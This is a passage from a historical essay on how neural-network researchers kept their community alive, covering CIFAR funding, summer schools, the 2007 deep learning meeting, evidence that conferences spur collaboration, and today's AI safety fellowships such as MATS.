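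Some accounts say that CIFAR gave the programme about $10 million over ten years, and others say about $10 million a year. The lower figure, roughly $1 million a year, seems much more likely. An evaluation by the Government of Canada (2022) put CIFAR's entire core budget in a later period at about $21 million a year. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* counts 14 CIFAR research programmes at a time when Bengio and LeCun had taken over from Hinton. Together, these figures give an average of about $1.5 million a year per programme, before overheads.

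By then the programme had 38 fellows. A million dollars shared among them is about $26,000 each, which would pay for flights, hotels and perhaps some of a student's time, but not a laboratory. Members still needed a university job and ordinary research grants, so the programme could do little for someone who had lost both.

The money was at least steady. CIFAR funds programmes for about five years at a time and renews most of them at least once. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, which shares the programme's current name, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. The first came four years before AlexNet, so Hinton did not need a famous result to keep his funding.

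Hinton later called the programme "crucial". *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) quotes a 2014 interview in which he said that CIFAR's basic idea of putting the best people in contact with one another had "worked really well". He was talking to the institute's own magazine, so he was unlikely to criticise the programme, but he praised the contact more than the funding.

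### The Toronto summer school

In 2005 the programme started a summer school in Toronto, modelled on the Connectionist Models Summer School. It lasted a week, and the organisers chose its 28 participants by competition. Sandusky reports that the school, which now also covers reinforcement learning, had more than 2,700 alumni by 2024.

The timetable for the second school survives as CIAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006), under the institute's older initials. Each of the five days had one long tutorial. Hinton taught the first and LeCun the second. Sam Roweis and Kevin Murphy then spent a day each on probabilistic models, including the kind of Bayesian network that had drawn many people away from neural networks in the 1990s, and Yair Weiss finished with visual perception. The school therefore taught students about competing methods as well as neural networks.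 Seventeen students also gave talks.

The students at the 2007 school gave 21 talks, according to CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007). Ilya Sutskever spoke about modelling sequences, five years before he, Krizhevsky and Hinton won the ImageNet competition. Raia Hadsell spoke about robots that learn to judge distant terrain. About half of the speakers came from the groups of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, whereas the founders of the 1986 American school had wanted to find isolated students. The Toronto school seems to have been at least as useful for introducing the students of three friendly laboratories to one another as for finding isolated ones.

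That may have been the more urgent job in 2007. A 25-year-old doctoral student in Montreal who met Sutskever could work with him, review his papers or hire his students for the next thirty years.

### December 2007, step by step

NIPS met in Vancouver that year, with workshops afterwards at the ski resort of Whistler on 7 and 8 December. In its *Call for Workshop Proposals* (2007), the three workshop chairs asked for proposals by 3 August and promised to decide in about two weeks.

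Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and their colleagues proposed a workshop on deep learning, but LeCun told Mitchell that NIPS turned it down. Nobody seems to have published the reasons, and the chairs' criteria could have supported either decision. The chairs wanted workshops that crossed disciplines and set an agenda, and said they preferred controversial topics. But their first criterion was a good fit with what people at NIPS cared about, "as evidenced by previous NIPS papers and workshops". A subject that reviewers have rejected for ten years will do badly on that criterion. The chairs accepted a two-day workshop on music and the brain (NIPS, 2007).

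So the group held a meeting anyway, with money from CIFAR. LeCun calls it a "pirate workshop" and says that hundreds of people came.

NIPS advertised the meeting on its own website, so it was less rebellious than "pirate" suggests. *Neuro-Thursday*, a NIPS notice about a morning of neuroscience talks on 6 December, also announced a "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting" from 2:00 to 5:30 that afternoon. The meeting was free, as was the bus that took people on to Whistler afterwards. The refusal and the announcement are consistent if the NIPS organisers wouldn't give deep learning an official place but were happy for the group to organise something alongside the conference.

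The time slot was also very good. The main conference ended at noon on Thursday and the official workshops began on Friday, so anyone interested in deep learning could attend without missing anything. At Whistler the meeting would have competed with every other workshop on the same day. The refusal quite possibly made the audience bigger.

The attendance figure comes from LeCun's memory. NIPS required separate registration, which had closed by the time of the surviving notice, but that could mean either that the room was full or that the deadline had passed. LeCun is also the main source for the claim that CIFAR paid, which is plausible because NIPS did not cover travel even for speakers at official workshops, and someone had to pay for the bus. A few thousand dollars that the group could spend without asking a conference committee may have been among the most useful money in the programme.

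Other researchers soon treated the afternoon as a landmark. When ICML (2009) hosted a workshop on learning hierarchies of features, its organisers referred readers to "the deep learning workshop held at NIPS, Dec 2007", as if it had been an official event. The accompanying reading list at the University of Toronto separated papers published since that meeting from earlier ones. By 2010 NIPS had an official workshop on the subject, and its organisers wrote in their call for papers, NIPS (2010), that they wanted to exchange ideas with the rest of the NIPS community.

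### Why they called it "deep learning"

LeCun says that he, Hinton and Bengio changed the name because people laughed at neural networks. The three also wanted a slightly broader term. He told Mitchell that "deep learning" just means training a complex machine with several nonlinear steps. A step is nonlinear if its output is more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Without such steps, extra layers add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

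The group used the new name carefully. In the announcement of the 2007 meeting, neural networks appear only once, in brackets, as an example of a "deep architecture". A reader who had dismissed neural networks in 1998 could read the first sentence without being put off.

LeCun does not remember who came up with the phrase "deep learning". He had used it before the meeting, in the title of a lecture he gave at the Toronto summer school in August 2006, "Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition".

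The name also reflected a scientific claim. In the same announcement, the organisers said that theoretical results "strongly suggest" that some complicated functions require many levels of processing. The usual example is a circuit that detects whether an odd number of its n inputs are 1, which extends the two-input problem that a single unit cannot solve. With only one layer of AND gates feeding into one OR gate (and inputs negated where necessary), the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. Combining the 20 inputs in stages, two at a time, takes only 19 small circuits that each check whether exactly one of two values is 1.

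This shows that depth can save a huge amount of work, but it does not prove that neural networks need depth. Their units are more powerful than logic gates, and a network with a single layer of 20 hidden units can solve the same problem. "Strongly suggest" was therefore about right at best. In the notice for the 2011 NeurIPS workshop *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, the organisers still listed whether hierarchical systems are more powerful as one of the field's controversial topics.

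Still, the new name was more than a disguise, because it told students how the new networks were supposed to differ from those of 1990, most of which had only one hidden layer.

### Finding enough reviewers

LeCun's explanation of why 2007 mattered is that NIPS and ICML at last had enough reviewers who knew something about neural networks.

A small increase in the number of such reviewers can make a surprisingly large difference. Suppose that each paper has three reviewers and gets in if at least two of them take the approach seriously. If a share p of the possible reviewers do, a good paper's chance of acceptance is

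3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If the share of sympathetic reviewers (p) triples from 10 to 30 percent, a paper's chance of acceptance rises nearly eightfold, from about 3 percent to about 22 percent.

Reviewing would not take many people either. Thirty papers with three reviews each need 90 reviews, which 15 people could write at six each. CIFAR's members and their students could have supplied that many, but conferences do not normally let people review papers by their own students, advisers or recent co-authors, which would rule out many reviewers in such a close group. They needed people who understood the methods but did not belong to the group, and a free afternoon for hundreds of curious people at NIPS is a good way to start finding some.

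The acceptance records only partly support LeCun. A paper on training deep networks one layer at a time, which CIFAR lists among the programme's selected publications, appeared in the NIPS proceedings for 2006. NIPS also let Hinton teach a tutorial, *Deep Belief Nets*, in 2007, the same year it refused the workshop. So the conference was already partly open to the subject. But Hinton and Bengio were well known, so their successes are weak evidence of how an unknown author would have fared. A proper test would need the scores of rejected papers, which conferences did not publish.

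Another, simpler explanation for the change is that deep networks had begun to give better results around 2006, and even a sceptical reviewer may accept a paper with good enough results. The best evidence that reviewers mattered independently of the results is the paper on labelling pixels that CVPR rejected and ICML then accepted, with different reviewers but much the same results.

LeCun had once been a programme chair of CVPR, so he knew that the current chair could not overrule three reviewers. He wrote to the chair anyway, saying that there was no point in machine-learning researchers submitting papers if nobody at the conference could understand them, and that he would tell his students not to bother.

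I would put a fair amount of weight on his explanation, with one reservation.

Reviewers who like an approach can accept weak papers as well as good ones, and an author whose work has finally been accepted is not well placed to notice this.

### ICLR and reviewing in the open

In 2013 Bengio and LeCun founded ICLR, a conference for work on neural networks that learn their own features. Researchers who submitted papers there could now expect reviewers who had trained such networks.

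ICLR also changed how reviewing worked. Authors put their papers online before anyone had accepted them. The reviews then appeared on a public website, where the authors and any other reader could reply. Reviewers could still remain anonymous. If someone at ICLR had asked why a program should learn features that a person could build in by hand, hundreds of people could have replied.

Openness has drawbacks. Reviewers knew who the authors were, which helps famous laboratories, and a student may hesitate to argue in public with someone who could be a future employer. Openness also doesn't guarantee good judgement. A paper submitted to ICLR in 2013 introduced word2vec, a quick way to turn words into lists of numbers that capture something of their meaning. The reviewers were sympathetic experts at a conference that LeCun had helped to found, but they did not think the paper good enough for the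 main conference, so it appeared in the workshop track. It became one of the most influential papers of the decade.

### The bet on pre-training

The CIFAR group also shared a technical belief that turned out to be largely wrong. LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton, Bengio, Ng and others were "all obsessed" with unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. They thought a very deep network needed it before backpropagation could work.

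They had a real problem to solve. Take a network with just one unit in each layer, where each unit multiplies the previous output by a weight w and applies a function f to the result a. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change at the bottom on the output at the top is

w₁f′(a₁) × w₂f′(a₂) × … × w_L f′(a_L),

where f′ is the slope of f and L is the number of layers. If every factor is 0.5, then after ten layers the product is about 0.001, and the lowest weights barely learn. If every factor is 1.5, the product is about 58, and the weights jump around wildly.

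Hinton's answer was to train the layers one by one. The first layer learns to model the raw data, such as unlabelled photographs. Its outputs then become the data for the second layer, and so on up. Each layer can be a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simplified version of the Boltzmann machine with connections only between visible units and hidden ones. The weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j changes by

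Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model),

where ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ is how often the two units are on together, first with real data and then when the network produces its own. This is close to the rule that Galland and Hinton had tried out for the 1990 summer school. Only after all this "pre-training" does backpropagation adjust the whole network, using whatever labelled examples there are.

Pre-training networks on unlabelled data was a reasonable idea in 2006. Labels were scarce, children seem to learn mostly without them, and networks trained this way had beaten the best existing methods on some tasks. But LeCun says it proved unnecessary, because backpropagation can train a deep network from scratch with a few changes. One is to replace the older S-shaped function with f(a) = max(0, a), whose slope is 1 whenever the unit is on, so it does not shrink the signal. Another is to keep the numbers in each layer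 within a sensible range. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft added connections that skip over layers, which made it possible to train networks with dozens or even hundreds of layers.

The group had some of the evidence much earlier, in LeCun's digit reader of 1989, which had several layers and learned by backpropagation alone. His colleagues could treat it as a special case, because a convolutional network reuses the same few weights across the image. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, which was not part of the programme, got excellent results on handwritten digits with large ordinary networks, plain backpropagation and graphics processors. Soon afterwards Bengio's laboratory found that the simpler function could make pre-training unnecessary when there was enough labelled data, so some of the correction came from within the programme.

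Even so, the belief lasted. One heading in Hinton's 2007 tutorial was "What is wrong with back-propagation?", and the official NIPS workshop of 2010 was titled *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left pre-training out of AlexNet in 2012 to keep their experiments simple, but wrote in the paper that they still expected it to help.

It is hard to say how much the group's closeness contributed to this. Before fast graphics processors, nobody could easily have tested the alternative on a large scale. But members met twice a year to criticise one another's unfinished work, and they still kept the assumption for several years. The neuroscientists had little reason to object, since learning without labels seems closer to how a brain learns. A student at the 2007 summer school would have heard Hinton lecture on restricted Boltzmann machines, followed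 by several other students who were building on them. LeCun told Mitchell that it is "surprisingly difficult to snap people out of a particular way of thinking". He was talking about the people who had rejected neural networks, but the remark also applies to his friends.

The mistake may even have helped the group. A reviewer in 2006 who did not want to read another paper about backpropagation might have looked at one about pre-training, a new algorithm with a new theory behind it. Pre-training also drew in students, who then learned how to train networks.

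Learning without labels has since come back for a different reason. Modern language models first learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in enormous amounts of text, and LeCun considers this kind of learning "the present and the future". But these models learn by ordinary backpropagation through every layer at once, which the group had thought would not work.

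## What the cases share, and whether meetings cause anything

By 2007, neural-network researchers had tried many ways of keeping in touch, from free email lists to a research programme that cost about $1 million a year. The table compares the main ones. Its last column covers the lean years from the mid-1990s to about 2007.

| Venue | Size | Who could take part | Yearly cost | Main function | Mid-1990s to 2007 |
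|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP group's meetings, 1981 to 1984 | Up to 16 members and a few guests | Invited researchers | Unknown | Exchanging unpublished work | Already over |
| Snowbird workshop | Unknown | Invited researchers | Unknown | Exchanging unpublished work | Continued, but turned to other methods |
| Summer school | 40 students in 1986 | Graduate students, by competition | Just under $30,000 in 1986 | Recruiting | Stopped after 1993 |
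| NIPS | About 600 people in 1987 | Anyone | Unknown | Judging work | Grew, but turned to other methods |
| INNS and IJCNN | 3,071 members after 14 months | Anyone | Unknown | Judging work, keeping morale | Continued |
| Connectionists list | Unknown | Active researchers and students | Very low | Exchanging unpublished work | Continued |
| Neuron Digest | 2,400 direct subscribers | Anyone | Very low | Recruiting | Running in 1996, then unclear |
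| Neuroprose | Thousands of papers | Anyone | Very low | Exchanging unpublished work | Lost ground to authors' own web pages |
| CIFAR programme | 38 fellows after 2014 | Invited researchers | Probably $1 million to $1.5 million | Keeping morale, exchanging unpublished work | Began in 2004 |

The biggest gap was in recruiting. Twelve years passed between the last American summer school and the first Toronto one. Someone who started a doctorate in 1994 could have become a professor before the Toronto school opened. Yet four summer schools at the 1986 price, adjusted for inflation, would have cost only about a fifth of what the CIFAR programme spent in a single year.

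The venues that lasted were either very cheap to run or useful to people who did not work on neural networks. NIPS, Snowbird and IEEE's neural-network council all accepted work on other methods, which helped the venues more than it helped neural-network research.

These cases are weak evidence about what meetings cause, because they all come from a field that eventually succeeded. Researchers in other unpopular fields may have run equally good summer schools and workshops and still given up. A better test would compare people who met with similar people who did not.

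### Evidence that meetings lead people to work together

In August 2012, the American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so we can see who would have been there. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) checked whether these people later wrote fewer papers together.

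They compared APSA with a similar conference in the Midwest, which had met as usual that April. Their estimate is

(APSA in 2012 − APSA in 2009–11) − (Midwest in 2012 − Midwest in 2009–11),

where each term is the share of participants who later wrote a paper with someone else on the same programme. Subtracting the Midwest figures removes any change that affected political science as a whole. The data covered 17,467 people. To leave out work that was already under way, the researchers ignored pairs who had presented a paper together, and counted only working papers that appeared at least a year after the conference and articles that appeared at least two years after it.

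Normally, about 15 percent of participants later co-wrote an article with someone else from the same conference. The cancellation reduced that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 percent. The loss was clear only among people at different institutions, who could not meet at work. When people from the cancelled meeting did publish together, their articles appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average.

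But Campos and colleagues found no significant fall in the total number of papers people published, and they saw weak signs that people had found other co-authors instead. The meeting seems to have changed who worked with whom, with little effect on how much work they did. It also helped their work get noticed. De Leon and McQuillin (2016) had earlier analysed the same cancellation in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*. They estimated that presenting a paper at the conference brought it 15 to 17 extra downloads within two years and made others more likely to cite it.

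Researchers can learn from an accident like a hurricane, but a planned experiment is better. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) persuaded Harvard Medical School to build an experiment into a competition for $800,000 in grants for medical imaging. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events. The 402 participants each went to a randomly chosen room of about 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half of the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked round and talked to them, and then they swapped.

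Four weeks later, 0.28 percent of the pairs who had shared a room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 percent of the pairs in different rooms on the same night. That is an increase of about 75 percent from 90 minutes of conversation. But only 19 pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway, so the result depends on about eight extra pairs. The increase was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in some versions of the analysis and only at the 10 percent level in others.

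Everyone had also received a booklet with every participant's poster and contact details. People could read about the researchers in the other rooms and write to them, but they were still more likely to team up with someone they had talked to. This supports the earlier suspicion that mailing lists and paper archives could not fully replace meetings. Boudreau and colleagues studied people in one city, most of them from four hospitals, whereas connectionists were scattered and had far more trouble finding one another.

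Sitting in the same lecture room may do less to start collaborations. Campos and colleagues found no sign that the APSA meeting had helped people in the same session to work together, though it seemed to help people with papers on the same broad theme. Most people at a conference session only listen. Organisers who want new collaborations probably have to plan the conversations too. They could use the mathematical model in *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, 2021), which estimates the chance that any two participants will form a team from their interactions at the conference and how well they knew each other beforehand.

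The closest match to Snowbird is the Gordon Research Conferences, a series of small scientific meetings in remote places. Each lasts a week and brings together 80 to 150 people, who apply with an abstract and share campus dormitories. Sessions run one at a time, and the afternoons are for informal activities. A place costs about $1,000, including meals and a room. In *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (2019), Chai and Freeman followed 1,254 attendees of 15 of these conferences, held on biological subjects between 1992 and 1995, from five years before the conference to five years after.

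For each attendee, they looked for one or two researchers who had not gone but had a similar record and worked on the same topics. Going increased collaboration with other attendees by 9.4 percent among people who had never written with anyone at the conference, and by 19.5 percent among those who already had a co-author there. As in political science, people's total number of collaborations did not change significantly.

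These numbers are less precise than they look. People who are looking for new collaborators may be keener to attend, so Chai and Freeman replaced actual attendance with a prediction based on each person's distance from the venue, experience and similarity to the typical attendee. This works only if those three things have no other effect on whom people write with. They almost certainly do have other effects, since experienced researchers have had longer to make friends. Without the correction, going to a conference appeared to increase collaboration more than tenfold for people with no earlier ties there. With it, the estimate fell to 9.4 percent. The study is therefore good evidence of the direction of the effect, but poor evidence of its size.

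The interviews are easier to interpret. A French scientist told Chai and Freeman about first hearing of microRNAs, small molecules that help control genes, in a train station on the way to a conference, well before anyone had published on them. Junior researchers gained more than senior ones. They were 64 percent more likely to form a collaboration with another attendee. This pattern fits LeCun's experience at the 1986 summer school better than Hinton's.

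It is less clear how similar the guests should be. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) report another experiment at a medical symposium, where electronic badges recorded who talked to whom among 15,817 possible pairs. According to their summary for managers, people learned and collaborated more when they had some interests in common, but those in the same field could come to see one another as competitors. If so, Hinton and Anderson chose their guests well in 1979, because the psychologists, engineers and physicists at La Jolla shared an interest in networks but were not competing for the same jobs.

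### What these results mean for a slump

Missing the 1979 La Jolla meeting may have mattered more to a connectionist than missing the 2012 APSA meeting did to a political scientist, because connectionists had almost nowhere else to go, while political scientists could attend several other meetings within a year. But APSA is also a huge meeting in a secure profession, so it is hard to know whether the 16 percent effect there would be larger or smaller among a few dozen people with little money.

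The Harvard experiment has the best design but is the hardest to apply to a slump. Its participants had strong reasons to find a partner quickly, because they were applying for money, each application needed at least two names, and the deadline was a month away. Two neural-network researchers who liked each other in 1998 might have had no funding to apply for.

The Gordon conferences are more like the connectionists' own meetings, but even they covered well-funded areas of biology, and Chai and Freeman followed people for only five years. The effects of contact can last longer. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* reports that scientists who served together on panels reviewing grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health cited each other more often for up to ten years afterwards, especially if they had met more times. This is encouraging for a yearly workshop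 like Snowbird, though citing someone takes much less commitment than staying in an unpopular field.

None of these researchers measured whether meetings stop people from leaving a field, which is what matters most in a slump. Even a small effect would matter. Suppose that 100 people work on an unpopular subject, that 10 percent of them leave each year, and that nobody replaces them. After ten years, 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, are left. If a yearly meeting reduced the annual loss to 8 percent, about 43 would be left, and the eight extra people could make up a research group or two.

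The finding that meetings change people's co-authors without increasing their output may also understate the benefit to researchers in a minority field. Whether a political scientist writes with a colleague from Ohio or one from Texas makes little difference to the field. But a neural-network researcher in 1998 who could find collaborators only among people working on support vector machines would probably have switched to that subject. The field of neural networks would then have lost another researcher, with no change in total output.

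### LeCun's years away

LeCun's career is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that good contacts keep people in a field. By 1995 he had attended the first summer school, worked as Hinton's postdoc and published at NIPS, and his own department ran the Snowbird workshop. He knew nearly all the important people in the field, but he left neural-network research in about 1996 and did not return until 2002.

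LeCun had already lost his engineers in the break-up of AT&T. He told Mitchell that the patents on convolutional networks also went to another company, NCR, where nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He could no longer work on the project he was proudest of, and he was "kind of depressed for a while". He and his colleagues had finished the technical work on the system by 1996 but took two more years to write the paper. He says everybody in the community had lost interest by the time it came out in 1998.

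Friends at other universities could not give him back his engineers or the patents, and AT&T paid his salary. He might have carried on if the CIFAR programme had existed in 1996, but a stipend and two meetings a year seem small compared with a new job as head of a department.

LeCun's return doesn't fit the theory either. He left AT&T early in 2002 to work on neural networks again, first at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, which was in trouble, and eighteen months later at New York University. The patents did not run out until 2007. CIFAR began funding Hinton's group two years after LeCun left AT&T, so the programme cannot have brought him back, although it may have made it easier for him to stay.

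The old friendships probably mattered most after LeCun returned. Hinton knew whom to invite in 2004, and he and LeCun had trusted each other since 1985. Without those ties, LeCun would still have been working on neural networks in New York, but the group might have taken years longer to form.

### Work in Japan and Lugano

Some of the most important ideas came from people who had little to do with Snowbird or the CIFAR programme. LeCun told Mitchell that Japan had "a separate ecosystem of research" on neural networks. In the 1970s Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, in which layers of small feature detectors cover the whole image. LeCun's convolutional networks used the same basic layout, but he could train all the layers together with backpropagation, which Fukushima did not have.

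Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Lugano worked on neural networks throughout the second lean period, gives more examples in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). He writes that Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train networks with many layers by gradient descent, which means changing all the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Amari and a student tested this on a five-layer network with two layers of adjustable weights. In 1972 Amari published a network that could learn to store patterns, ten years before Hopfield's famous paper on a very similar network.

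Schmidhuber also dates the function f(a) = max(0, a) to 1969, when Fukushima used it. Some forty years later, it helped the CIFAR group train deep networks without pre-training. Nobody in 1969 knew what the function would be good for, so reading Fukushima might not have saved the group any work, but closer contact between the two communities might have helped someone notice the function sooner.

Schmidhuber's own group was working on the problem that signals shrink or explode as they pass back through many layers. In his account, the group identified it in 1991. The same thing happens in a network that reads a sequence, such as a sentence, because each step in the sequence acts like another layer. The solution, which Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, was long short-term memory (LSTM). In its original form, the network has a memory cell whose content c changes only by addition:

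cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + (new information at step t).

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published LSTM in the middle of the second lean period, without the support of a Canadian research programme. In an LSTM cell, ∂cₜ/∂cₜ₋₁ = 1, so an error signal can pass back over a thousand steps without shrinking or growing. By Schmidhuber's count, LSTM became the most cited neural network of the twentieth century.

This shows that the North American circle was not necessary for good work on neural networks, but it doesn't show that people can do without any community. The Japanese researchers had their own, and Schmidhuber had colleagues and a long-lived institute. These people were not completely cut off, either. Schmidhuber had a paper in the 1990 summer school volume, and the LSTM paper appeared in *Neural Computation*, which Terry Sejnowski had founded. LeCun found the Japanese work in a library as a student, when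 he knew nobody in the field, so print could reach a stranger across a language barrier, though it could take ten years.

### Who gets the credit

Schmidhuber argues that the usual history of deep learning leaves most of these people out. The announcement of the 2018 Turing Award, which went to Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, stated that the use of neural networks to recognise patterns was introduced in the 1980s. Schmidhuber objects to this statement in particular, and he is clearly right on that point, because Rosenblatt had been doing this in the 1950s.

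Schmidhuber's evidence also counts against LeCun's account of the 1960s. LeCun told Mitchell that people were already looking for a way to train networks with several layers but that nobody found one that worked, mostly because their units were binary. A unit that jumps straight from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the slope gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the weights. But Amari's method did not use binary units throughout, and Schmidhuber points to a second success in Soviet Ukraine, where Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa built networks one layer at a time from 1965. They fitted each new layer to the data, then tested its units on separate data and removed those that did not help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko's method had produced a network with eight layers.

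One reply to Schmidhuber on the Connectionists mailing list in 2021 was that he should not write this history because he is part of it. Schmidhuber admits an apparent conflict of interest, since he gives his own team's work a prominent place, but he says he knows more about the subject than others and has a duty to share what he knows. The objection is weak anyway, because most histories of deep learning depend on interviews with people like Hinton and LeCun, who also have an interest in the story.

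Another reply was that backpropagation is just the chain rule, which Leibniz published in 1676, so nobody in the twentieth century deserves much credit for it. Schmidhuber answers that backpropagation is an efficient way of applying the chain rule to a large network, among many inefficient ones, and he credits the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa, who published it in 1970. His answer seems right, because a program that changed a million weights one at a time to find the effect of each would have to run the network about a million times. With backpropagation, it needs only one pass forward through the network and one back.

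A stronger objection is that Schmidhuber sometimes gives credit for mathematics that its inventors did not connect with learning machines. He calls the method of least squares, which Legendre published in 1805, the first neural network. The method finds weights w that make

Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

as small as possible, and this is indeed what a network with one layer and no thresholds does. But astronomers used it to work out orbits, and nobody learned from Legendre how to build a machine that recognises handwriting. Being first is also only one kind of contribution: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did more than Linnainmaa to spread backpropagation.

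The dispute affects how much credit people give the venues. If the history leaves out Amari, Ivakhnenko and Linnainmaa, nearly every advance seems to come from people who met at La Jolla, Snowbird or CIFAR, and the meetings look essential. Including them makes the meetings look less important for making discoveries and more important for getting other people to take them up. This roughly fits the studies of conferences, which found that presenting a paper made others more likely to cite it.

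### Faster computers and more data

Another explanation for the success of 2012 is that computers had become fast enough. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was billions of times more expensive when Amari ran his experiment in the 1960s than it is now, and one of his section headings is "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" There was also more training data. LeCun had about 5,000 images of handwritten digits at Bell Labs in 1988, and the ImageNet competition offered 240 times as many images, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

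The connectionists' meetings produced neither the data nor the computing power. Computer-vision researchers put ImageNet together, and graphics processors were fast because people wanted better video games. Cardon and colleagues also give data and computing power a large part in the comeback, but they stress how much skilled work it took to use them. The vision researcher they interviewed remembered that the graphics processors of the time "weren't great". Krizhevsky had to get several of them to work together, and the researcher thought the network would have failed without Krizhevsky's extraordinary programming.

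Hardware explains when the breakthrough came much better than it explains which team made it. All the teams in the 2012 competition had the same photographs, and anyone could buy a graphics processor. LeCun remembers that Krizhevsky presented the result without explaining what a convolutional network was, and that only a handful of people in the packed room knew. Hardly any of the other teams knew how to build a neural network, so they had not been waiting for faster chips to run one.

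So the community had a real but limited effect. If Hinton's group had broken up in 2005, Schmidhuber's would still have been training large networks on graphics processors in 2010, and someone would probably have tried one on ImageNet within a few years. The Canadian programme may have brought the breakthrough forward by two or three years. It also meant that dozens of trained people were ready to build on the breakthrough, more than Schmidhuber's group alone could have supplied from Lugano.

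### Cold fusion

Cold fusion is a useful comparison because its supporters also kept meeting after most scientists had lost interest. In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water with a palladium electrode, and said the apparatus gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Most other laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and within a year or so most physicists had dismissed the claim.

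Believers in cold fusion held their first international conference in Salt Lake City in 1990. They still hold these conferences, and they also have newsletters and a journal. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported in *Nature* that it had looked for cold fusion for several years and found no evidence of it.

So a community can last for more than thirty years without being right. In terms of probability,

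odds that a field is right after it survives = odds before × P(survives | right) / P(survives | wrong).

If good meetings help people with a wrong idea carry on as much as people with a right one, the fraction is close to 1, and survival is almost no evidence of who is right. Cold fusion conferences probably did much of what Snowbird and the CIFAR programme did for their members. People at the cold fusion conferences could discuss failed experiments without being laughed at.

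Unlike supporters of cold fusion, neural-network researchers had results that outsiders could check. Even when neural networks were least popular, banks were using LeCun's to read cheques, and a sceptic could test one on new images and count the mistakes. In 2012 Hinton's group entered a competition that other people designed and judged. Supporters of cold fusion have never had a result that a sceptical laboratory could reliably repeat.

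## Where AI safety researchers meet and train today

In 1979 a small conference in La Jolla could hold the neural-network researchers who mattered most to one another. AI safety research is already much bigger. A 2025 count of organisations and their staff came to about 1,100 full-time jobs, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 2025 jobs involved technical work, such as testing AI models or working out what goes on inside them, and about 500 were in policy and other non-technical work.

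The count is rough and probably too low. Its compiler estimated many staff numbers from web searches, partly with an AI tool, and left out people who spend only some of their time on safety. No good breakdown by country seems to exist, but the best-known training programmes and shared offices are in Berkeley and London.

Training has grown faster than employment. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may finish AI safety fellowships, which are a few months of supervised research, in 2026. That is roughly twice the number of jobs counted a year earlier. Some of these people already have jobs or will go on to a second fellowship, but the field would have to grow very quickly to employ the rest. Employers also complain that they can't find enough experienced researchers to supervise beginners. Neural-network research in the late 1990s, by contrast, had plenty of experienced people but hardly any way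 to recruit students.

### From application to research project at MATS

The largest fellowship is MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It began as a side project of students connected with Stanford, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, made its first grant to the project in 2019, for $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three in 2026.

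Getting in is hard. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. Language models then graded the rest against written criteria. On the empirical track, by far the most popular, the total score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills,

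where the technical score was half machine-learning engineering, 30 percent software engineering and 20 percent mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the project area directly, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant.

An applicant with the same mark on everything would therefore lose 20 percent of the total for having distant experience. This makes sense if fellows have only three months to produce something. But MATS says it wants people the usual routes overlook, and the formula makes it harder for them to get in. It would have put a good physicist who had never worked on neural networks at a disadvantage, and physicists like that contributed a great deal to the field in the 1980s.

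At the next stage, 804 applicants chose mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7 percent of all original applicants. The first connectionist summer school took 40 of nearly 150 applicants, about 27 percent.

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS has added standard tests of coding and research judgement for empirical applicants, and it matches people to mentors using both sides' rankings. Applicants name two referees, whom MATS contacts only if the application gets far enough. A student whose professors know nobody in AI safety probably has a better chance under this system than under the connectionist school's 1993 rules, which required two letters from every applicant. MATS used a language model to grade the applications for summer 2026, but it generally forbids applicants to write their answers with one.

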